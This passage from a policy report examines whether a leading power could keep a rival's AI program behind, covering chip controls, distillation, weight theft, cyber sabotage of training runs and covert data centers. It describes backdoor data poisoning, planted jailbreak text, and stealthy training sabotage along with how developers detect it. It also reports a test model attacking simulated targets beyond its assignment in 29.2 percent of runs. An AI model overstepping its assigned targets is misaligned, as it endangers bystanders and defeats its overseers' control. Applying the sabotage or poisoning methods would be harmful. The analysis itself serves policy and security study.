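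A month earlier the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, had put commercial-scale Chinese production of these machines in the mid-2030s. Five machines that still need testing are not commercial scale, though *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treats the news as an embarrassment for that forecast. Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that a factory machine has to be accurate, fast and reliable over thousands of wafers. At 20 a year, Aishengna would need 17 years to replace the ASML machines China already has. The forecast could still be too pessimistic, since building a first working machine is often the hardest step.

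Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is much harder. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. According to StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors*, former ASML engineers built it by reverse engineering, partly with components from older ASML machines. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. Beijing wants it to do so by 2028.

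People close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. Lenses absorb EUV light, so the machine has to steer it with extremely smooth mirrors. The German company Carl Zeiss makes these mirrors for ASML, and the Chinese project has struggled to match them. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years".

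In 2026, the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source with a claimed output of 15 watts. A brighter source exposes more wafers an hour. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that early versions of one ASML production machine had 125 to 150 watts, and that even this was too little for high-volume manufacturing. Langdao also seems to have measured its light before the mirrors, which lose much of it. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the light source, which is only one component of a lithography machine, three to five years from mass production.

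ASML had its own first EUV prototype in 2001, but chips made with EUV reached the market in volume only in 2019. China should be faster because it knows that the technology works and has hired people who built it. If it took half of ASML's 18 years, it would be making EUV chips in volume around 2034. Huawei is partly counting on doing without EUV. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that the company aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031, using new circuit layouts on older machines. Density is only part of performance, and nobody outside Huawei has verified that this can work at volume.

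Optimists and skeptics are often answering different questions. China's output can double every year while its share of world compute shrinks, if Nvidia's output grows faster. Anthropic may well be right that China will stay far behind for the rest of this decade, but in the 2030s and 2040s it will probably be able to make several times as many chips, in factories that use fewer foreign parts.

### Getting more from the same chips

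The compute needed for a given capability also keeps falling. Researchers call this progress in *algorithmic efficiency*, and it comes from better network designs, cleaner data and cleverer training methods, among other sources. DeepSeek's V4, for example, has up to a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) but uses only about 37 billion of them at each step, so it needs far less computation than a model of the same size that uses them all.

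Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), analyzed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the training compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly 3 times a year. In December 2025, Epoch AI gave a central estimate of about 6 times a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

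A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated that the compute needed to reproduce an existing AI capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. He called this catch-up progress. It should be faster than progress at the frontier, since latecomers can learn from the leader. The upper figures may be too high, because this kind of measure also counts it as real progress when latecomers have only trained for the benchmark.

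These rates matter greatly for a policy of exclusion. The table shows how long a rival with a fixed stock of chips would take to reach a given capability if it started with one eleventh or one thousandth of the compute that capability now requires.

| Efficiency gain per year | Starting 11 times short | Starting 1,000 times short |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 26 months | 6.3 years |
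| 6 times (Epoch AI) | 16 months | 3.9 years |
| 16 times (catch-up, low) | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 60 times (catch-up, high) | 7 months | 1.7 years |

The gains can't continue at these rates forever, and nobody knows where they will stop. If they stop soon, a low enough cap on a rival's chips could permanently prevent it from developing a dangerous capability. If they continue for even a few more years, a cap that works today will fail unless the leader keeps lowering it by taking away chips the rival already has.

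Efficiency gains don't necessarily let a rival overtake the leader, because the leader can use the same methods. Rhodium Group, writing about DeepSeek's early models, expected foreign developers to adopt DeepSeek's techniques and use the savings to build bigger models. If the leader has eleven times as many chips as the rival, and a new method makes every chip three times as productive, both sides gain but the ratio is still eleven to one.

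But shared progress shortens the rival's delay. With compute growing fourfold a year, a rival with an eleventh of the leader's chips is about 21 months behind. If methods available to both sides also improve threefold a year, the leader's effective compute (chips multiplied by efficiency) grows twelvefold a year, and the rival is only about 12 months behind. If the methods improve sixfold a year, the delay falls to about nine months. This may explain a good part of why Chinese models trail American ones by only months even though Chinese compute is much further behind.

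The calculation assumes that the rival gets each new method as soon as the leader does. American labs publish much less than they used to, so the rival may have to wait or find the method itself. Some methods also help large developers more than small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that most of the measured gains since 2012 depended on scale, above all those from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and that the gains were much smaller at small scale. A rival short of chips would benefit less than the table shows.

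### Copying through distillation

Companies routinely distill their own models, training a smaller "student" on the answers of a stronger "teacher". In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 along with smaller models from Alibaba and Meta that it had trained on about 800,000 samples, most of them R1's worked solutions. One of these students, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's solutions, solved only 47 percent.

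So distillation can save a developer much of the work of discovering how to solve a class of problems. The student still performed worse than its teacher, and DeepSeek concluded that going further would take stronger base models and more training by trial and error, both of which need compute. A distilled model can also seem more capable than it is. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style and impressed human raters, but improved little on tasks that those answers didn't cover.

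American labs say that Chinese competitors distill their models on a large scale. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's May paper quotes an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that calls distillation the "back door" Chinese labs depend on. It also quotes a former ByteDance researcher who describes distillation as a shortcut that saves those labs from building their own data pipelines.

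DeepSeek has denied part of this. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, it said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its own model might have learned from them indirectly. Outsiders can't easily check either side's claims because they can't see the American labs' account records or the Chinese labs' training data.

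The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's allegation would come to 80 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) if each contained 5,000. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Distillation on this scale could improve how a model reasons, writes code or uses tools, but the Chinese labs would still have had to do nearly all the basic training on their own chips. Anthropic says that a lab also needs a minimum amount of compute to distill effectively.

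A leader could make distillation harder. Anthropic suggests that American labs share information about suspicious accounts and that Congress state clearly that such copying is illegal. The second proposal implies that current law leaves room for doubt. A lab could also withhold its best model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but it would then give up most of the revenue from it.

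### Stolen weights and open ones

Stealing a model's weights gives a rival more than distillation does, because the rival gets the model itself. The weights of a model the size of V3 would fit on a single portable drive. In a 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, Sella Nevo and colleagues identified 38 distinct ways to attack a lab and judged that protecting against the most capable states would take years of additional work.

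A rival that steals the leader's model can run it, remove its safeguards, train it further, and distill from it without limit and without anyone noticing. It doesn't automatically get the training data, the code or the experience of the people who would build the next version. One theft therefore brings the rival up to the leader's current level, but the stolen model loses value as the leader builds better ones. The rival still needs chips to run many copies of it.

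The Chinese espionage that Western officials describe publicly has focused on chips. Buckley and Barnes report in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* that China's Ministry of State Security set up a team to help companies obtain and smuggle advanced chips and to gather intelligence about the industry. Their sources are anonymous officials, and Beijing has called a related allegation, about spying on Nvidia's chief executive, "pure fabrication". If the report is right, Chinese intelligence also sees hardware as the main obstacle. Its priorities could change quickly if the leading power developed a model worth far more than the chips.

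A rival can get *open weights* without stealing them, because the developer publishes them for anyone to download. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a detailed account of how it trained the model. Once thousands of people have copied the files, no government can take them back. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the US government couldn't stop their release by regulating American companies. Anthropic thinks that Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models to themselves, which would slow the spread of strong models.

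Open weights most hinder efforts to suppress AI programs in countries other than China. India or Russia can adapt a published model with relatively few chips instead of training a capable one from scratch. Any state with a data center can therefore have at least the capabilities of the best open model, and the leader can't take those away without attacking or controlling the computers that run the model.

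### Soviet computing under CoCom

The strongest precedent for keeping a rival behind is the Soviet computer industry. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which kept lists of goods that members agreed not to sell to communist countries until 1994. While the controls were in place, the Soviet Union went from a respectable position in computing to a poor one.

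The Soviet Union had a working electronic computer by 1951, built by Sergei Lebedev's group in Kyiv and one of the first in continental Europe. Lebedev's BESM-6 of 1967 performed about a million operations a second, roughly a third as many as the best American machine of 1964. But in the late 1960s the Soviet leadership decided to copy IBM's System/360 instead of developing Soviet designs further. When the copies came out in the early 1970s, IBM had already moved on to its next series. By the 1980s, Western estimates commonly put Soviet computers five to ten years behind, and the best scientific machines further behind.

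CoCom's export controls were partly responsible for the Soviet lag in chipmaking. Soviet agents could obtain individual computers and chips, though West German and Swedish customs officers seized parts of an American VAX computer on its way east in 1983. An engineer could learn a circuit's layout from a stolen chip, but making a million copies with few defects took precise equipment, very pure chemicals and long experience. CoCom restricted the equipment, and Soviet factories never got good at mass production.

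The Soviet system itself was probably responsible for more of the country's lag in chips. In his history *Chip War* (2022), Chris Miller describes how the minister in charge of electronics ordered his engineers to copy an American chip exactly. Miller argues that copying guaranteed they would stay behind, since American chips improved every year. Soviet industry also had almost no consumers to sell to. American chipmakers financed each generation of chips with sales of the previous one, first to the military and then to businesses and households, while Soviet planners rewarded factories for meeting quotas. Different ministries built machines that couldn't work together, and the state, which restricted photocopiers, was reluctant to distribute personal computers.

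Other cases help separate these causes. The West also denied the Soviet Union its missile and nuclear technology, but the Soviets kept up in those fields. A government can build a few thousand warheads by concentrating its best people and ignoring the cost, but it can't make cheap chips that way. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan started far behind in chips and reached the front. Access to American equipment and licenses helped them, but they also had companies that would have gone bankrupt if foreign customers had rejected their products. Russia did not develop an advanced chip industry after CoCom ended. This is weak evidence because its economy was collapsing at the time, but it fits the view that export controls were not the main obstacle.

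China resembles 1970s Japan more than the Soviet Union, because its companies compete fiercely and sell to a huge domestic market. According to Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress*, SMIC's profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 123 percent higher than a year earlier. The Chinese state-owned newspaper credits the export controls with speeding up self-reliance, a claim that suits Beijing, but the profit can still fund further research. China is worse off than the Soviet Union was in one respect. Soviet buyers could seek equipment from dozens of Western firms, whereas only one company makes EUV machines, which are far more complicated than anything on CoCom's lists.

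Even the Soviet Union was not shut out of computing. It got mainframes, microprocessors and personal computers, each of them years after the West. CoCom export controls and Soviet planning together kept the country behind for decades, but its computers kept improving, and in 1990 its engineers had machines that no country could have built in 1965.

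## Could cyber sabotage keep a rival's training runs from succeeding?

A leader that can't keep chips out of a rival's hands could instead break into the rival's computers to damage or slow its training runs. Cyber sabotage is cheaper than bombing a data center and easier to deny. But to suppress the rival permanently, it would have to keep succeeding for years against engineers who suspect they are under attack.

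### What an attacker could damage

A model learns from trillions of words, many of them from the public internet, so an attacker can tamper with its training data without breaking into anything. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls this a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker can't tell whether the planted text will get past the developer's filters or have the intended effect. Companies keep most of the data for the later stages of training private, so tampering with it usually takes an insider.

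A small amount of planted text can change how a model behaves. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 documents were enough to give a model a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular phrase. The same number worked on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But a backdoor doesn't make a model less capable when the phrase is absent. The documents can teach the model how to respond to the phrase because it appears nowhere else in the data. Making the model worse at mathematics would be harder, because the documents would have to outweigh all the correct mathematics in the data. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about hidden behavior than about lost capability, but a rival could still use nearly all the capabilities of a backdoored model.

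An attacker could also tamper with the software that divides the training work among thousands of chips and combines their results. A small fault there could make every step of the run less useful. Banerjee and Aarne don't analyze such attacks, but consider them "quite plausible", especially in an intense arms race.

Chips are a third target, and a leader that supplies them could tamper with them before export. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. If a rival discovered tampering, it would have strong reason to stop buying the leader's chips. The leader's export controls would then stop working, because they only hurt a rival that wants the chips.

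The last target is power and cooling. Industrial controllers, which are small computers that operate pumps, valves and switches, run both systems. If either system fails, the chips have to stop, and everyone in the building will notice.

An attack on power or cooling is usually *open disruption*, which the victim notices at once. Attacks on data, software or chips can instead aim for *quiet degradation*, in which training continues and the developer doesn't know anything is wrong.

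### Can a developer tell sabotage from bad luck?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, expect states to try covert sabotage first. In their account, hackers or coerced insiders degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Developers can't predict exactly how capable a model will be, so they may blame their own methods. The rival would lose months of work without knowing there was anyone to retaliate against, and it might even abandon a good method.

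Large training runs are interrupted so often that a few extra failures caused by sabotage would be hard to notice. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Faulty hardware caused most of them. But because failures are so common, Meta's engineers had designed the system to recover from them, and it still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training.

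A sabotaged training run could recover because developers regularly save its complete state, called a *checkpoint*, and can restart from there. Checkpoints also help expose tampering. According to Banerjee and Aarne, developers record how well the model performs at each one, so damage to the weights shows up as a sudden drop in performance. Developers can also detect replaced weights by computing a short code from each file and later checking that the file still produces the same code.

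Sabotage that degrades a model slowly and subtly is harder to spot, but developers can check for it by comparing the model's *training loss* with the loss they predicted. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts its training data, and it falls along a fairly smooth curve as compute increases. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. If a run drifts well above the predicted curve, engineers will look for a fault, whether or not they suspect sabotage. They can also repeat part of the run on separate machines and compare the results.

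Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument is stronger for particular abilities. Developers can predict a model's loss much more precisely than they can predict whether it will be good at, for example, finding software flaws. They also have less experience predicting the results of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, which now accounts for much of the improvement in frontier models. Sabotage would probably be hardest to detect in this kind of training.

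The need to stay hidden still limits the damage. If frontier developers quadruple their compute each year, an attacker who wastes 20 percent of a run's compute without being noticed sets the rival back by about two months. Wasting 80 percent would set it back by more than a year, but engineers would almost certainly find the cause before then.

A developer that suspects interference can disconnect its training computers from outside networks, limit who may change the code, and investigate its staff. These measures slow its own researchers, even if the suspicion is false. They also stay in place and protect the next run.

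### How much time an attack costs

The delay from a cyberattack depends mainly on how long it goes unnoticed. Suppose a training run should take 100 days and an attacker starts corrupting it on day 20. Once the developer finds the attack, it spends 10 days cleaning its systems and then restarts from the day-20 checkpoint, with 80 days of training left.

| When the developer finds the attack | When the run finishes | Delay |
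|---|---|---|
| Day 22 | Day 112 | 12 days |
| Day 90 | Day 180 | 80 days |
| Day 130, after a month of testing the finished model | Day 220 | 120 days |

If the developer can't work out when the attack began, it may have to restart from the beginning, which adds another 20 days. In the last case, restarting might be better anyway. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, as Ho and colleagues found for language models, the same result takes about a third less compute by day 140. The developer could begin a new run with better methods and finish around day 206.

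Open disruption usually destroys less work. If someone cuts the power, the developer loses the work done since the last checkpoint, perhaps an hour's worth, plus the time needed for repairs. Reinstalling software might take days. Replacing wrecked power transformers could take a year or more because manufacturers have long order backlogs. China would probably replace them faster than most countries because it makes so much electrical equipment.

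To stop the rival in this example completely, the attacker would have to corrupt the run again as soon as it resumed and stay hidden for almost four months each time. That means about three successful attacks a year on a developer that has just recovered from the previous one. China has at least five serious developers (Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot), so stopping them all would take about fifteen successful attacks a year. The attacker would also need another way to deal with the models a rival already has, since sabotaging training runs doesn't affect them.

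### Stuxnet

The best-documented attempt to sabotage another state's strategic program with software is Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially admitted to it. Its apparent target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate out the form that reactors and bombs use.

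The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so someone had to carry Stuxnet in. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, suggest that employees could have unknowingly brought it in on removable drives after using infected computers outside. Getting it in this way could have taken months. Once inside, Stuxnet looked for particular models of the devices that set the speed of the centrifuge motors, and left other equipment alone. International inspectors visited the plant regularly and still didn't know which models it used, so if Natanz was the target, the attackers had better information than the inspectors did.

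Stuxnet then changed the motors' speed while switching off the warnings that would have alerted operators. The centrifuges were designed to run at 1,064 hertz. In the sequence researchers understand best, the malware raised the frequency for 15 minutes toward 1,410 hertz, close to the point where the rotor flies apart, and then returned it to normal. About 27 days later it slowed the motors sharply for 50 minutes, and after another 27 days the cycle began again. Engineers would have seen machines breaking now and then with no obvious cause.

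In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, out of a peak of 8,692. Albright and his coauthors considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, but called their assessment preliminary because poor manufacturing could also have been the cause. Officials close to the inspectors put normal failures at up to 10 percent a year, or nearly 900 machines at that peak. Stuxnet may therefore have broken about as many centrifuges in a few months as normal failures would in a bad year.

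Iran's output of enriched uranium recovered so quickly that it's hard to find the setback in the production figures. Iran produced it significantly faster between November 2009 and February 2010 than in the months before, and kept up the new rate afterward. But in August 2010 six groups of 164 centrifuges each were still out of action in the worst-affected part of the plant, and Iran was using more uranium gas than before for the same output. By November, about 1,000 more centrifuges were enriching uranium than at the previous inspection. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

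Early estimates of the damage were much higher. The security company Kaspersky Lab said Stuxnet might have set Iran back by five years or more. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, reviewed the inspection data and found the evidence of any impact circumstantial and inconclusive. She judged the 2009 version "neither very effective nor well-timed" and thought Stuxnet might even have benefited Iran. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she argued that Iran learned from the attack to protect its plants better, and that the rest of the world relaxed because it believed the program had suffered a major setback.

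The political scientist Jon Lindsay reached a similar conclusion in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), writing that Stuxnet had caused at best a "temporary slow-down" in the rate of enrichment. He argued that only a rich state with first-rate intelligence agencies could have built it, and that even then the results were modest. In his view, this showed nearly the opposite of what many commentators had claimed, which was that cyberweapons let weak states threaten strong ones. His argument is somewhat encouraging for a leading AI power, since we assume it is strong, but only if a modest result would be enough.

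Langner (2013), one of the engineers who had taken the malware apart, disagreed in *Stuxnet's Secret Twin*. He revealed that an earlier, subtler version had infected Iranian control systems as early as 2007, and concluded that cyberweapons work and would matter greatly to military strategy. Neither side disputes that enrichment grew, and Barzashka allowed that it might have grown faster without Stuxnet. The inspection data can't settle whether it would have, because they don't show what Iran would have done without the attack.

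Stuxnet probably makes sabotaging an AI program look easier than it would be. Developers can restore a training run from a backup, which Iran couldn't do with a shattered centrifuge. AI labs also employ some of the best programmers in their countries, while the operators at Natanz were nuclear engineers who left default passwords in place and known security flaws unrepaired. But AI researchers may take longer to realize that a bad result isn't their own fault, because they change their methods constantly, while a centrifuge plant does the same thing every day and its operators know what normal looks like.

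### Would a second attack work?

Lindsay returned to Stuxnet in *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange of letters with Lucas Kello, an Oxford scholar who sees cyberweapons as a much bigger change to international security than Lindsay does. Lindsay pointed out that once researchers had discovered Stuxnet, security experts around the world analyzed it and gave Iran repairs and advice for free. The attackers, by contrast, had spent years on reconnaissance, and Washington had reportedly approved $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear program, not counting what its intelligence agencies had already spent on people and infrastructure.

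Lindsay also argued that secrecy limited what Stuxnet could do. Its designers apparently feared getting caught, so they made it wear down the plant's efficiency instead of causing a sudden breakdown, which would have done more damage. But Kello counted stealth among the operation's strengths. Both could be right, since stealth let the attackers stay inside for a long time but kept them from doing much damage at once.

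Attackers can apparently repeat quiet sabotage as long as the victim doesn't discover it. In April 2026, researchers described Fast16, malware from 2005 that spread through a network by itself and altered the results of software for precise calculations and physical simulations. Schneier (2026) writes in *Fast16 Malware* that it was deployed against Iran and was almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States. Its name had already appeared in a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, according to SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware 'Fast16' Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions*. If these attributions are correct, Iran was sabotaged by software at least three times, first by Fast16 in 2005, then by the early Stuxnet from 2007, and then by the later version in 2009 and 2010.

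Fast16 is also a closer parallel to quiet attacks on AI training than Stuxnet is, because it produced wrong answers instead of breaking machines. Nobody has shown publicly how much harm it did. An engineer who gets a wrong answer from a simulation may waste months on a bad design, or repeat the calculation on another computer and find the problem the same day.

After Stuxnet became public, sabotage of Natanz continued, but explosions in 2020 and 2021 did the best-known damage. This is consistent with cyber sabotage having become harder, though the attackers may simply have wanted a bigger effect. An attacker who uses explosives also loses much of the deniability that made software attractive.

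The rival's developers would also learn from attacks on one another. In 2010 Iran had one main enrichment plant, while Chinese AI development is spread over many companies and data centers. If one company found malware in its training software, Beijing could have the rest looking for it within days. An attacker could use different methods against different companies, but it would then have to pay for several operations on the scale of Stuxnet.

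Few AI companies could keep a determined state out today. The weaknesses RAND found in the protection of model weights also expose training runs to sabotage, because many of the same break-ins would let an attacker alter a run. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rate priorities for the whole field of AI security. The experts rated a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important, but it is not among the ten priorities the paper lists as most cost-effective. Several of the researchers work for firms that sell AI security, a conflict of interest they disclose, but RAND had independent reviewers check the report.

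Sabotage would be a problem for the United States too if it led, since Chinese hackers could sabotage its training runs in return. It would also be the main worry if China led, because the United States is a practiced attacker and Chinese labs may be no better protected than American ones. Whichever country leads, the rival can't safely assume that its own computers haven't been compromised.

Barnett and Scher point out that mutual sabotage would require an odd level of security, strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to see and disrupt each other's projects. A government that takes AI seriously will try to be much more secure than that. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that AI-driven monitoring may make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If it does, a leader that still wanted to stop its rival would have to threaten air or missile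 strikes.

Cyber sabotage works poorly as a threat. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends deterrence by sabotage against its critics. But as Lindsay argued in 2014, a cyberattack usually works only if the victim doesn't know about the weakness it exploits. A leading power that describes its weapon to make the threat believable helps the rival defend against it, while a vague threat may not deter anyone.

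### Attack and defense with AI

People planned and carried out all of the attacks described above, but AI models can now do much of the work. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full control, in three of ten attempts. It was the first model to do so. However, no one was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

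In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, about seven months after first treating a model as "High". In OpenAI's safety framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. The rating is OpenAI's own, and it doesn't show whether Astra could break into a data center that a government is actively defending.

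These abilities favor an attacker that has the better model. Finding unknown flaws used to take scarce experts, which is one reason Stuxnet was so expensive. If a model can find them cheaply, it matters less when a defender discovers one, because the attacker has others, and a leader could attack five labs almost as easily as one. A leader could also keep its best model to itself. If Chinese models trail American ones by seven months, American hackers would have each new model for seven months before Chinese defenders had its equal, and they would get a better one before that advantage ended. Huawei's software may also contain more flaws than Nvidia's because it is newer and less tested.

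But defenders can use the same kind of model, and they have the source code and the right to change it. After a developer fixes a flaw, no attacker can use it again. Firefox's developers fixed an unusually large batch of flaws with Mythos Preview's help, which shows how fast repairs can go. A lab needs to secure only the machines that do its training and the few ways into them, not a whole country's software. It can have a model read every change to the training code and watch every run for odd results, which would be tedious for people. Even a model seven months behind the best might find most of the flaws that matter, since it would have been the best in the world seven months earlier.

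How well sabotage works depends largely on whether the rival can fix flaws in its software faster than new ones appear. If a good model can find nearly all the exploitable flaws in a modest amount of software, a careful rival could eventually fix them, and a leader with a better model would find nothing left. But if AI writes new code faster than anyone can check it, there will always be more flaws. The attacker probably gains more from AI in the next few years, because it needs only one way in while the defender still has many flaws to fix. Over decades the defender's chances look better, since a rival that expects sabotage can keep its training software small and change it slowly. Finding and fixing software flaws would still do little to stop a bribed employee from sabotaging a training run.

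Using AI for sabotage also creates a risk for the leader, because the AI may attack systems it wasn't told to attack. In September 2026 the UK institute reported further tests, which The Next Web described in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. With OpenAI's safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, through software those targets relied on. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent. If a government sent such a model into a Chinese data center, the model might also attack a hospital or a power company. Stuxnet, which used no AI, spread far beyond Iran because it had to reach machines its designers couldn't reach directly.

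### Has anyone done it?

No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival state's training run. Banerjee and Aarne think such attacks are unlikely at current capabilities, because the United States and China are not yet in an urgent race for human-level AI and weapons development does not yet depend on AI. They expect attacks to become more likely as AI becomes more important to the military. Models that can break into networks may already have made them more likely.

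The closest public example involves an insider at ByteDance, which said in October 2024 that it had fired an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The interference reportedly lasted about two months. ByteDance denied rumors that the sabotage had affected thousands of chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. One intern apparently wasted weeks of his colleagues' time, but ByteDance remained one of China's leading AI developers.

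Banerjee and Aarne also describe a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, which let users get around the model's safeguards. He acted alone and did not make R1 less capable, but he showed that an outsider can influence a leading Chinese model without breaking into the lab.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no government has tried to sabotage a training run. More than twenty years passed between Fast16's use and its public exposure, and a lab that found sabotage might keep quiet to protect its reputation. But if any state has been sabotaging Chinese training runs, it has not stopped Chinese models from staying within months of the best American ones.

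## Could a rival hide an AI program?

A leader can't sabotage or bomb a training run it doesn't know about, so a rival that expects attacks has good reason to run a *covert program*, an AI project whose chips, site or purpose it conceals. Whether the program stays hidden depends mainly on how many chips it needs, since a hundred fit in a shipping container but a site with a million is about as hard to hide as an airport.

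### Looking for heat

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. Analysts who search satellite images for data centers therefore look for cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group finds sites for its public database. Cooling units usually look like boxes with fans on top, standing around the building or on its roof. The analysts also look for rows of backup diesel generators and for an electrical substation. In China the substation is often inside a building of its own, so they look for the cables coming out of it.

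The images are most useful to someone who already has a tip. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts searched pictures of the county and found a large area of newly cleared land. They recognized the buildings on it, which looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They can estimate how much power a site's computers use, usually to within a factor of 1.4, by counting and measuring the fans.

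On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI's database of frontier data centers covered an estimated 45 percent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 percent. A year earlier it had covered about 15 percent, with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). It now lists 96 sites, still mostly in the United States. These figures don't show how well anyone could find a hidden site. Epoch AI leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024 and gives priority to large ones, so much of the missing compute is in buildings nobody is hiding. It also relies on news reports, building permits and company announcements, which a government wouldn't publish for a secret site.

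*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews each detection method and concludes that outsiders can find most sites above about 10 megawatts, enough power for 10,000 H100-equivalents. An *H100-equivalent* is the compute of one Nvidia H100, a unit that lets analysts add up chips of different kinds. The table shows what reveals a site at each size.

| Size of site | Cooling visible from above | Who else uses that much power around the clock |
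|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s, 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, plus smelters, paper mills and some hospitals |
| 1,000 H100s, 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges |
| 100 H100s, 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioners on a 12-meter container | Millions of mid-size businesses in the United States alone |

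The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program to distinguish data centers from other buildings in satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample included no data centers between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real detection limit could be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have methods unavailable to open research.

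The limit could also be higher for some buildings. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, though it wasn't designed to be inconspicuous. It can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips, probably equivalent to more than 10,000 H100s. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as newer chips produce more heat in the same space.

Infrared satellites could help, because a working data center stays warm after nearby buildings have closed for the day. The imaging company SatVu told DataCentreNews UK that it can take infrared images day and night at a resolution of 3.5 meters, and that a future fleet might pass over a site up to 20 times a day, though these are the company's claims about a product it sells. SatVu also plans to monitor steel and cement works, but a rival could put its chips inside such a plant, where their heat would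 not seem unusual.

Electricity records would narrow the search, because data centers draw about as much power at night as during the day and few other buildings do. But a rival's utilities won't share their records, so the leader would have to steal them. The records would also turn up other steady users, such as cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 of these in the United States alone, the largest drawing as much as 500 megawatts. The rival could also keep a site out of the records by generating its power on site, although the generators' heat and need for fuel could reveal it.

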